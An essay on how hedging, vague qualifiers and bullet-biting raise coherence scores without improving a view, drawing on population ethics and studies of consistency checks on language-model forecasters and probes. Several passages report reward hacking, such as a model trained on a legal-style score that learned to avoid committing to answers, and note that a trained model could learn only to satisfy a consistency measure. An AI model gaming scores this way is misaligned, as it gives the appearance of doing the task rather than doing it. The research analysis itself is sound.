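# Hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting as cheap routes to coherent philosophical views

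## Why coherence is used to judge philosophy, and three cheap ways to raise it

A philosophical view is coherent when its claims are free of contradiction and support one another. Philosophers have long judged views by their coherence, and some researchers now want to judge AI systems' philosophical answers the same way. But a view can become more coherent without becoming any better. Its holder can hedge, reducing their commitment to a claim by lowering their confidence or adding qualifiers, while still appearing to hold a view. The claims can become vacuous, ruling out little or nothing. Or the holder can bite the bullet, keeping a theory by accepting a consequence that nearly everyone finds absurd.

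Coherence appeals to people as a test because philosophy mostly lacks a way to check whether an answer is right. Software can check a proof and a clinical trial can test a drug, but nobody has a procedure that settles whether insects are conscious. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, considers this the biggest part of why it is hard to get good philosophy out of AI systems. But people can often check whether two answers are consistent with each other. Suppose one person thinks bees are conscious and another thinks they are not. Both will agree that someone who says "every animal with a brain is conscious" and also "bees are not conscious" has made a mistake, since bees have brains. Caspar Oesterheld, who is studying whether consistency could serve as a training signal for AI models, starts from the observation that people disagree about the answers but mostly agree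 about which answers must go together.

That agreement shows only that something must be given up, not what. Bentham's Bulldog worries that careful reasoning might only make beliefs consistent and leave wrong starting points in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a similar, old objection that any coherent system of beliefs could have an equally coherent rival that is incompatible with it. Most defenders of coherence respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In ethics, considered judgments have a similar role. These are verdicts that a person holds with some confidence after reflection and uses as starting points for theory.

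### Consistency and coherence

Consistency is the absence of contradiction among a set of claims. For credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, it means obeying the laws of probability. Coherence is consistency plus mutual support, meaning that the claims make one another more likely or explain one another. "Copper conducts electricity", "Mozart wrote operas" and "Lisbon is in Portugal" are consistent but don't support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of three claims that do: John was at the scene of a robbery, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these follows from the other two, but each is more likely given the other two.

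In an influential 1985 account, the philosopher Laurence BonJour made logical consistency necessary for coherence and treated the other factors as matters of degree. On his account, coherence rises with the probabilistic consistency of the beliefs and with the number and strength of the inferential connections among them. It falls as the system splits into poorly connected parts and as unexplained anomalies accumulate. He said little about how to weigh these factors against each other. Counting connections also favours larger systems merely because they are larger. An obvious repair is to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs, but then someone can raise the score by holding fewer beliefs. For example, ten beliefs with fifteen connections have a density of 1.5. Dropping a belief with only one connection leaves nine beliefs with fourteen connections, a density of about 1.56.

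### Why a consistency test cannot catch the three moves

Goodhart's law is the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. In AI training, the measure is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality developers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such a score tends to track real quality early in training and to diverge from it later, when superficial marks of quality dominate.

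In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on a score based on the number of citations, the number of legal terms of art, and length, with no penalty for failing to answer. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%. Sahoo and Shenk also prove that under such a score a model does at least as well by never committing to an answer, assuming it can write equally lawyerly prose either way. The experiment doesn't establish that this caused the drop, because responses grew until they filled a fixed length limit, which may have cut off the answer line at the end. The score did not measure coherence, but a consistency test also fails to penalize a view for leaving out a claim.

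The gap is easy to prove. A set of claims is consistent if all of them are true together in at least one possible case. Withdrawing some of the claims leaves the rest true in that case, so every subset of a consistent set is consistent. A person who hedges until they no longer assert a claim therefore cannot create a new contradiction by doing so.

Weakening a claim in a consistent set also keeps the set consistent. For example, "lying is always wrong" entails "lying is wrong except in unusual circumstances", so if the original claims can all be true together, the claims can still all be true together after the qualified version replaces the strict one. The same holds for any claim and anything it entails. Carried far enough, this kind of editing leaves only claims that are true in every possible case. Such claims are consistent, but they have no content, in the sense that they rule nothing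 out.

Accepting the absurd consequences of a consistent theory never makes it inconsistent, because those consequences are true in every case where the theory is true. A contradiction appears only if the theory's holder also judges one of the consequences to be false, and the bullet-biter gives up that judgment.

So none of these edits can lower a consistency score, and when a set starts out inconsistent they can raise it.

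### Four claims that cannot all be true

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, contains a conflict simple enough to work through by hand. The philosopher Derek Parfit discovered it in the 1980s, and the version here comes from *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008). Numbers represent how well a life goes: positive for a life worth living, zero for a neutral one, and negative for a life worse than none.

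Benign addition is the principle that a world becomes better if everyone in it gains and some new people with worthwhile lives join them. Huemer defends it by appealing to self-interest, since the original people are better off and the newcomers would rather have their lives than not exist.

Non-anti-egalitarianism is the principle that, if two worlds have the same population and one has a higher total of well-being, a higher average and a more equal distribution, that world is better. Anyone who denied this would have to think that equality is bad in itself, and almost nobody does.

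Transitivity is the principle that if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z. The usual defence is to imagine someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, they will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A. They then have A again, but less money.

The remaining claim is that the repugnant conclusion is false. Parfit gave that name to the thesis that for any world full of happy people, a world of people with lives barely worth living would be better if it had enough of them. Most philosophers reject the thesis, usually because it seems plainly false to them.

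Now compare three worlds. Huemer's populations are a million times larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

| World | Inhabitants | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 1 person at 101 and 99 people at 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Z | 100 people at 3 | 300 | 3 |

A+ is better than A by benign addition, because the original person has gained a point and the 99 newcomers have lives slightly better than neutral. Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism, because the same hundred people now have a higher total, a higher average and complete equality. By transitivity, Z is better than A. But everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, and anyone who denies the repugnant conclusion for A holds that no such population is better than A. At these welfare levels, any number of newcomers above 49 gives the same result, and so does a larger or happier starting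 world if enough newcomers are added.

Logic alone does not determine which claim to drop. Ranking worlds by average well-being preserves everything except benign addition. Ranking them by total well-being keeps all three principles but implies the repugnant conclusion. Other theorists have given up non-anti-egalitarianism or transitivity. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys impossibility theorems, which are formal proofs that various sets of attractive conditions cannot hold together, and concludes that choosing a theory looks like choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

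### Three exits

A person who starts out asserting all four claims can hold them with less confidence, reword them until they no longer conflict, or accept the repugnant conclusion. (Rejecting one of the principles outright also counts as bullet-biting, because it has counterintuitive results too.) They can also leave the conflict unresolved for a while. In the 2026 conference paper *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that even language models should treat moral consistency as a norm that good, openly stated reasons can override.

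Each of these moves has a cheap form and a legitimate one. A move is cheap when it raises a coherence score without making the view better argued or closer to the truth. Both forms may leave a person with the same list of claims, but in the legitimate form the person had a reason for the change that didn't depend on the score.

The first way is to lower one's confidence in each claim. At least one of the four claims must be false, but a person can divide their belief equally among four possibilities, in each of which a different claim is false and the other three are true. Each claim then gets a credence of 0.75, which the laws of probability permit, and the person still appears to believe all four. Grilo (2022), in *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, collected actual credences from readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Fourteen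 people rated the three principles, with median credences of 85.5% for benign addition, 90% for non-anti-egalitarianism and 98% for transitivity. Only six rated the repugnant conclusion, at a median of 27.5%. These figures would break the laws of probability if one person held them all, but they come from different groups. Among the six, the product of each person's credences in the three principles also had a median of 27.5%, so Grilo tentatively judged the answers consistent. With only six respondents, this is little more than an illustration, and we can't tell from the numbers why anyone doubted a premise.

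The doubt may be honest. Huemer grants that one can know an argument fails without being able to find the flaw, as most people do with Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. Someone who finds all four claims plausible and cannot find the fault ought to have middling credences. Hedging becomes an easy way out when a person lowers their credences just far enough to remove the clash, with no new ground for doubt and no change in what they go on to argue. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls allowed moral theorists to discard judgments in which they have little confidence. Under that rule, lowering confidence in an awkward judgment far enough also frees a person from having to make their theory fit it.

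A principle can be reworded to avoid a contradiction and still have real content. Some theorists hold that an extra life improves the world only if it lies above a critical level, which is higher than the point at which life is worth living. Suppose that level is 10 and benign addition is restricted to newcomers above it. The restricted principle follows from the original, so it cannot introduce a contradiction. It also removes the clash in the table, because the newcomers in A+ live at level 1 and the principle no longer implies that A+ is better than A. But if the 99 newcomers have lives at 11 and Z contains a hundred people at 13, the argument runs as before, and a crowd only slightly above the critical level is better than the one very happy person. Parfit (2016) describes these theorists as accepting a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion. Whether that is tolerable depends on how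 good a life at the critical level is, which people can argue about. A vaguer rewording, "adding people with good lives can be an improvement when the circumstances are right," also avoids the clash, but only because it does not say which circumstances are right.

That leaves accepting that Z is better than A. Knight treats biting the bullet as an ordinary step in the search for reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting considered judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. The step needs grounds, and Huemer lists some signs that an intuition deserves revision: it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, there is a plausible account of a bias that could have produced it, more than one independent argument tells against it, it has no support from other intuitions or a satisfactory theory, and the opposite view has a natural explanation.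 He thinks the intuition against Z shows all of these signs. For example, people cannot picture the difference between a million lives and a billion. His case is controversial, but accepting Z is a respectable option. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 others agree that entailing the conclusion is not enough to show a theory inadequate, although they differ over why and take no common position on whether the conclusion is true.

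The easy way to bite a bullet is to accept a counterintuitive conclusion without having reasons for it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whom Knight quotes, warned that claims may support one another only because the person holding them has ignored whatever counts against them. This is unusually tempting in population ethics. As Greaves points out, the conditions of every existing impossibility theorem include the denial of the repugnant conclusion, or of a close relative, so a person who accepts the conclusion and its relatives escapes all the theorems at once. That person would get full marks on a consistency test whether they had worked through Huemer's arguments or had only noticed that accepting these conclusions avoids the theorems.

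## Hedging with probabilities

A short calculation shows how much confidence a person has to give up to keep all four claims about population ethics without breaking the laws of probability.

### How much doubt a conflict requires

The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the credence in it, so a credence of 0.9 leaves a doubt of 0.1. If four claims cannot all be true, the probability that at least one is false is 1. That probability cannot exceed the sum of the four doubts, so the doubts must sum to at least 1. The sum can be larger than 1 because it counts a case more than once if more than one claim is false in it.

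A credence of 0.9 in each of the four claims breaks the laws of probability, because the doubts must sum to at least 1 and these sum to 0.4. Credences of 0.75 just meet the requirement. The doubts need not be equal. The median answers in Grilo's survey leave doubts that sum to only 0.54. Anyone who shares the medians for the three principles has to give the repugnant conclusion a credence of at least 0.735.

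The more claims a contradiction involves, the less someone has to lower their confidence in each one to be coherent. Ten claims that cannot all be true can each have a credence of 0.9, and a hundred can each have 0.99. This is often reasonable, since the author of a long history book may believe every sentence in it and still expect that one of them is wrong. But it also makes hedging very easy for someone whose contradiction involves dozens of claims.

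Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure how badly a set of credences breaks the laws of probability. (They call credences that obey these laws "coherent", but "consistent" is more exact, because the credences don't have to support each other.) The score is the distance to the nearest set of credences that some probability distribution could produce. If distance means the sum of squared differences, four credences of 0.9 score 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, because the nearest consistent set has 0.75 for each claim. At 0.8 the score falls to 0.01, and at 0.75 it reaches 0. It is also 0 for all lower credences, so a person with a credence of 0.2 in every claim scores the same as one with 0.75.

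### A system that answers 0.5 to everything

A system that answers 0.5 to every question gives a question and its paraphrase the same probability, as it should. Its answers for a claim and the claim's negation sum to 1. It never rates "A and B" as more probable than A, because it rates them equally. It also satisfies P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), since both sides equal 1.

These answers would all be right if a single coin toss made A and B both true on heads and both false on tails. The system therefore passes any check that holds in that situation.

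Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every claim fails when the claims exclude one another. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, the probabilities assigned to them sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Assigning 0.5 to everything also breaks the rule for conditional probability, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), because the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25. If A and "A and B" were equally likely, B would be certain given A.

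Choosing a different constant doesn't help. The negation check allows only 0.5 and the three candidates allow only 1/3, so no single number passes both. But a more careful system can hedge on everything and still pass. It treats unrelated claims as separate coin tosses, giving A and B 0.5 each, "A and B" 0.25, "A or B" 0.75, and B given A 0.5. Each of the three candidates gets 1/3. These numbers come from a valid probability distribution, so no consistency check can find a fault in them. The system has to work out how the questions are related, but it needs no opinion about any of them. Checks on exclusive options and conditional probabilities therefore expose only hedging that ignores those relations.

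### Consistency checks on forecasting models

Forecasting is useful for studying whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of negation tests, 12.5% of paraphrase tests and 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-3.5-turbo had them in 52.6%, 30.8% and 68.6%. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would have had no violations on any of the three tests.

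Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write down the opposite question and answer the two together. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%, and the result on Bayes' rule did not change significantly. The researchers could not compare these results with GPT-4's accuracy because the outcomes were still years away.

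Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did make that comparison. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All were resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. From these they built sets of related questions, usually 500 sets for each of ten checks, and asked each model every question separately. To measure inconsistency, they treated the models' probabilities as prices for bets and computed the profit a trader could guarantee. A set fails if that profit reaches 0.01, which is about what a trader can make from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation.

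The accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a constant answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between the models' inconsistency on each check and their Brier scores. A positive number means less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

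| Check | What probability requires | Constant 0.5 | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | equal answers to equivalent questions | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
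| And | P(A and B) within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A)P(B given A) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
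| Double conditional | the same rule for three claims | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The constant forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. On the conditional check, a trader can make a guaranteed profit of about 0.069 against it, nearly seven times the threshold.

With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions, so consistency was moderately related to accuracy. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, and Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from better models being better at both. They also excluded every forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than the constant hedger's score.

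On the news questions, the three checks that a model fails by always answering 0.5 have the three highest correlations. The two conditional checks also have the highest correlations on the site questions, although the "but" check does not. The easier checks may carry little information because a model can pass them by keeping its probabilities near 0.5. The conditional checks may instead correlate better because they require more reasoning. The comparison includes fewer than fifteen model set-ups, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

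Paleka and colleagues also tried to use consistency to improve a forecaster, with more worrying results. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its answer with the one that the trader's best bets implied. The corrected forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn only to satisfy the measure, and point out that forecasting 50% on everything passes several checks. They expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. But the system with separate coin tosses would pass them all with only a consistent model of how the questions fit together, so passing may require less than they expect.

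### Adding a reward for confidence

A natural way to discourage middling answers is to penalize them directly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) did this in contrast-consistent search, an early method for finding what a language model represents as true without using any correct answers.

The method starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers inside the network. They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself is less of a clue. Then they train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into two probabilities: p⁺ that the "Yes"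 text is true, and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is the square of the smaller probability, so it is 0 only when the probe assigns one of the texts a probability of 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
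| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Without the confidence term, 0.5 and 0.5 would get a perfect score. Burns and colleagues call this a degenerate solution, meaning one that scores well but defeats the purpose of the score. With the term, it has the highest loss of any consistent answer. But "cats are mammals" has the same loss at 0.9 as at 0.1, and an honest 0.5 about a fair coin is penalized as much as an evasive 0.5. As the last row shows, a probe that had to give one constant answer would do best at 0.4, because the lower confidence penalty outweighs the small penalty for inconsistency.

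Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues decided which side of the probe meant "true" by choosing the labelling that gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle settle this without the correct answers. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is false, so the side where it puts "both are true" must be the false side.

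Conjunctions would rule out a probe that swaps true and false throughout, but a probe can also track something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every other question. The two numbers always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0.

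The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, so they ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and fed them to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and in many training runs the probe instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts included a character called Alice giving her opinion of the film, the probes predicted her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when Alice's opinion was repeated several times. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the gap in the original argument: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

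Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency requirements would help, because a language model can represent other people's beliefs, which satisfy those requirements too. The problem is at least as great in philosophy, where a committed utilitarian and a committed Kantian could each be consistent and confident on every question in ethics while disagreeing about half of them.

The confidence term in contrast-consistent search works only for one claim and its negation. Hess and Levine generalize it with a loss that adds a measure of indecisiveness to their measure of inconsistency. One of their candidates for measuring indecisiveness is entropy, which is higher the more uncertain a probability distribution is. Several distributions may fit the same credences, so Hess and Levine use the one with the highest entropy.

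For the four claims about population ethics, this term is about 3.9 bits if the credence in each claim is 0.5. Credences of 0.75 give 2 bits, because they imply that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Full confidence in three claims and none in the fourth gives 0, the best possible score. So the term penalizes hedging, and it penalizes thorough hedging most. But a person can get a perfect score by biting a bullet and rejecting any one of the four claims, however poor the reason.

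A score that measures only consistency can still reward confidence if the answers are noisy. Hess and Levine show that, for some measures of distance, a probe with random errors of size S has an expected inconsistency of roughly S²p(1 − p)/2 when it aims at a credence of p. This is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, because the same error moves a middling probability further than an extreme one. Overconfidence may therefore be an easy way for a noisy probe to appear consistent.

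### Scoring rules and missing outcomes

Forecasts allow a much better deterrent, a proper scoring rule. This is a penalty, applied once the outcome is known, that forecasters expect to be smallest if they report exactly what they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is 0 only when q equals p.

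Someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.5 therefore expects a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.09. Someone who believes 0.5 and reports it also expects 0.25, but reporting 0.9 would raise their expected penalty to 0.41. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search would instead reward this second person for moving away from 0.5 in either direction.

Proper scoring rules also give a reason to be consistent. Hess and Levine restate a theorem by Predd and colleagues that, for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set scores better whatever happens. If exactly one of the four conflicting claims is false, credences of 0.9 incur a total penalty of 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84, and credences of 0.75 incur 0.75. If more of them are false, the gap is wider. A person at 0.9 can therefore know, without finding out which claims are false, that moving to 0.75 would improve their score.

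Someone with full confidence in the three principles and none in the denial of the repugnant conclusion is also consistent, so the theorem does not establish that 0.75 is the right level of confidence. They would incur no penalty if they were right, but a penalty of 2 if one of the principles were the only false claim. Whether to hedge or commit depends on how good their evidence is, and only outcomes can show whether they judged that well.

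Most philosophical questions never produce an outcome to score credences against. Paleka and colleagues built a further set of 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028, but nobody can say when we will learn whether benign addition is true. A philosopher who privately believes a claim at 0.9 and reports 0.5 therefore faces no penalty. A grader could score credences against the majority view among experts, but that would reward predicting what experts think. A scoring rule can still apply to the parts of a philosophical argument that have checkable answers, such as whether the argument is valid or whether people really fail to picture large numbers.

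### Asking what follows if the other claims are true

Asking a hedger conditional questions can get some commitment from them without waiting for an outcome. The person with a credence of 0.75 in each of the four claims should lower their credence in any one of them to 2/3 on the supposition that one of the others is true, to 1/2 on the supposition that two are, and to 0 on the supposition that all three are. The last credence is 0 for anyone who has consistent credences and gives the other three claims some chance of being true together.

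So one can ask the hedger how likely the repugnant conclusion is if all three principles are true. The only consistent answer is 1. A hedger who still says 0.275, because the conclusion seems absurd, holds inconsistent views, which the separate credences did not reveal. One who says 1 has conceded that Huemer's argument is valid, and can then discuss which principle is doubtful.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. The last category represents suspended belief, so a model with no view need not appear evenly split between true and false. They also applied probes to statements of the form "Given x, P". To measure a belief's stability, they suppose each of the other statements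 the model does not reject, one at a time. Stability is the share of these suppositions that leave the belief above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, each of the four claims at 0.75 would count as a belief by itself, but its stability among the four would be 0, because supposing any other claim lowers its probability to 2/3.

The probabilities that Dies and colleagues measured were seldom exactly consistent, but the adjustments needed to make them consistent were small, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 in the three subject areas. The earlier studies used the models' stated answers and this one used their activations, so the result doesn't show that models have improved since GPT-4. Stability provided information that credence alone did not. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than stable ones with similar credences when a user repeatedly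 challenged them. The researchers could train their probes on correct labels because the subjects were the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, but nobody has such labels for the principles of population ethics.

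## Qualifying claims until they rule out little

Someone who doesn't want to lower their credences can change the claims instead. Suppose a person is sure that transitivity and non-anti-egalitarianism are true and that the repugnant conclusion is false. Together, these beliefs contradict benign addition, so the person starts changing that principle.

### Five ways to weaken benign addition

In this table, "a benign addition" is a change in which everyone in a world gains and new people with worthwhile lives join them.

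| Edit | What the person now claims | What the claim still excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the claim | Nothing about adding people | Nothing |
| "In most cases" | Most benign additions make the world better | Half or more of them failing to do so |
| An exception | Benign additions make the world better unless more than ten newcomers join per existing person | A smaller addition that fails to make the world better |
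| "Or" | Benign addition is true or the repugnant conclusion is false | Benign addition being false while the repugnant conclusion is true |
| An open term | Benign additions make the world better if the newcomers' lives are good in the relevant sense | Nothing, until someone says which sense is relevant |

The four claims cannot all be true, so the three other than benign addition together imply that it is false. Someone who keeps those three but takes no view on benign addition is still committed to denying it. Checking their stated claims for contradictions won't reveal this, because the three are consistent with each other.

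Qualifying the principle with "in most cases" removes the clash because the step from A to A+ may be an exception. But the qualified principle rules out much less. Suppose there are ten possible additions, each of which either improves the world or doesn't, which makes 1,024 possible patterns. The strict principle allows one of them, and a version that exempts one named addition allows two. A version that says more than half of the ten improve the world allows 386, and no single case can refute it because it implies nothing about any particular addition. And since there are infinitely many possible additions, "most" means little until someone explains how to count them.

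The exception in the table keeps far more content, but it only makes the argument one step longer. It blocks the original step, in which 99 newcomers join one person. But the argument can instead start with one person at 100, raise them to 101 and add ten people at 1. The total is then 111, so by non-anti-egalitarianism a world of eleven people at 11, with a total of 121, is better. Raising those eleven to 12 and adding 110 people at 1, again ten newcomers per existing person, gives a total of 242, and a world of 121 people at 3, with a total of 363, is better still. By transitivity this last world is better than A, and everyone in it lives at the same level as the people in Z. "Except where the addition leads to the repugnant conclusion" would block the argument, but that wording doesn't show which of the two additions fails to improve the world.

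The version with "or" follows from the person's existing belief that the repugnant conclusion is false, so it adds nothing to their view, although mentioning benign addition may make them seem to take it seriously. The open term lets its user place the threshold for a good life above 1 when someone brings up A+ and below 1 when the conversation moves on.

Some qualifiers correct a mistake in the original claim. Suppose the existing people gain because they enslave the newcomers, whose lives are still slightly better than nothing. Many people would deny that this improves the world, including people who have never heard of the repugnant conclusion. Adding "provided nobody gains by wronging the newcomers" answers that counterexample. The clash remains, though, because the newcomers in A+ could live on a distant island where nobody wrongs them. The only reason to limit the claim to ten newcomers,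 by contrast, is to avoid the clash, since there is nothing objectionable about an eleventh.

So it helps to ask whether a person would still want the qualifier if they had never noticed the contradiction. A qualifier that removes the contradiction can pass this test, as a critical level would if someone had independent reasons to accept it.

### Language models repairing definitions

Philosophers have refined definitions through counterexamples since Plato. When Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back debts, Socrates asks about returning a borrowed weapon to someone who has since gone mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play both parts. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote short definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One model described a scenario that the definition would misclassify,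 another revised the definition, and these steps repeated. The instructions barred the revising model from switching to a different concept, trivializing the definition or merely listing exceptions.

In the longer experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, with six separate chains for each concept. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the results. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its grade for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The grade for accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that were valid, meaning the definition did get the scenario wrong, fell from 48% to 9%. Results were similar in chains where the models could see all earlier rounds. Despite the instructions, the models often responded to a valid counterexample by adding a long list of exceptions.

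Attackers came to find valid counterexamples four-fifths less often, but accuracy did not improve after the second round. The counterexample rate alone would have suggested that the definitions got far better. The long definitions are not vacuous, because a definition with many exceptions can still sort every case, but clauses added for past scenarios may not help much with the next one. Another possibility is that the models found longer definitions harder to attack. When Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, compared with 17% to 30% in the second half of the game.

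Human judges were much stricter than Opus. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus games. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human and Opus, the human rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. One scenario presented children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game that the definition wrongly excluded. Opus agreed, appealing to developmental psychologists, but four of the five humans thought it was not a game. Opus still agreed moderately well with the human majority, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pairs of humans reached only 0.10 to 0.38.

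If the humans are right, many of the repairs added a qualifier to answer a counterexample that wasn't valid, so Drucker and Mahowald treat the model's validity rates as upper bounds. The flat accuracy curve relies on Opus alone, because the humans rated only counterexamples. People also didn't play the game under the same conditions, so we don't know whether they would have done better in 50 quick rounds. Philosophers do improve their analyses over decades, and newer models may also be better at it.

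### Testing whether part of a claim does any work

Engineers have a more mechanical way to find empty claims. In model checking, software checks whether every possible run of a design satisfies a specification, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies this trivially, and a mistake in the design may be why none occurs. In 1997 Beer and colleagues described an efficient way to detect such cases for a restricted class of specifications, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to richer ones in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if they were made stronger.

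For simple logical formulas, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines the test as follows. Replace one part of the formula by "true" and then by "false". If neither replacement changes the verdict, the formula is vacuous in that part. Take a simplified specification, "every day with a request has a grant", and three records of two days each. Putting "false" for "has a grant" gives "no day has a request". Putting "true" for "with a request" gives "every day has a grant". (The opposite replacements always give a statement that holds, so they can be left out.)

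| Record | Original | "No day has a request" | "Every day has a grant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests and no grants | holds | holds | fails |
| A request and a grant on day 1, neither on day 2 | holds | fails | fails |
| A request and a grant on day 1, only a grant on day 2 | holds | fails | holds |

The original claim holds in all three records, but both of its parts matter only in the second. The first record contains no requests, so the claim would hold whatever happened to grants. In the third, grants occur every day, with or without a request.

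A philosopher could run the same test on a principle and a list of cases. For example, benign addition could be restricted to newcomers above a critical level of 10. In the original example with A, A+ and Z, the newcomers live at level 1, so the restricted principle holds trivially, and so does "Adding people above level 10 always makes the world worse." The two principles give different verdicts once the list includes newcomers at level 11. The result therefore depends on the list, and philosophers have no agreed list to use in place of the engineer's design.

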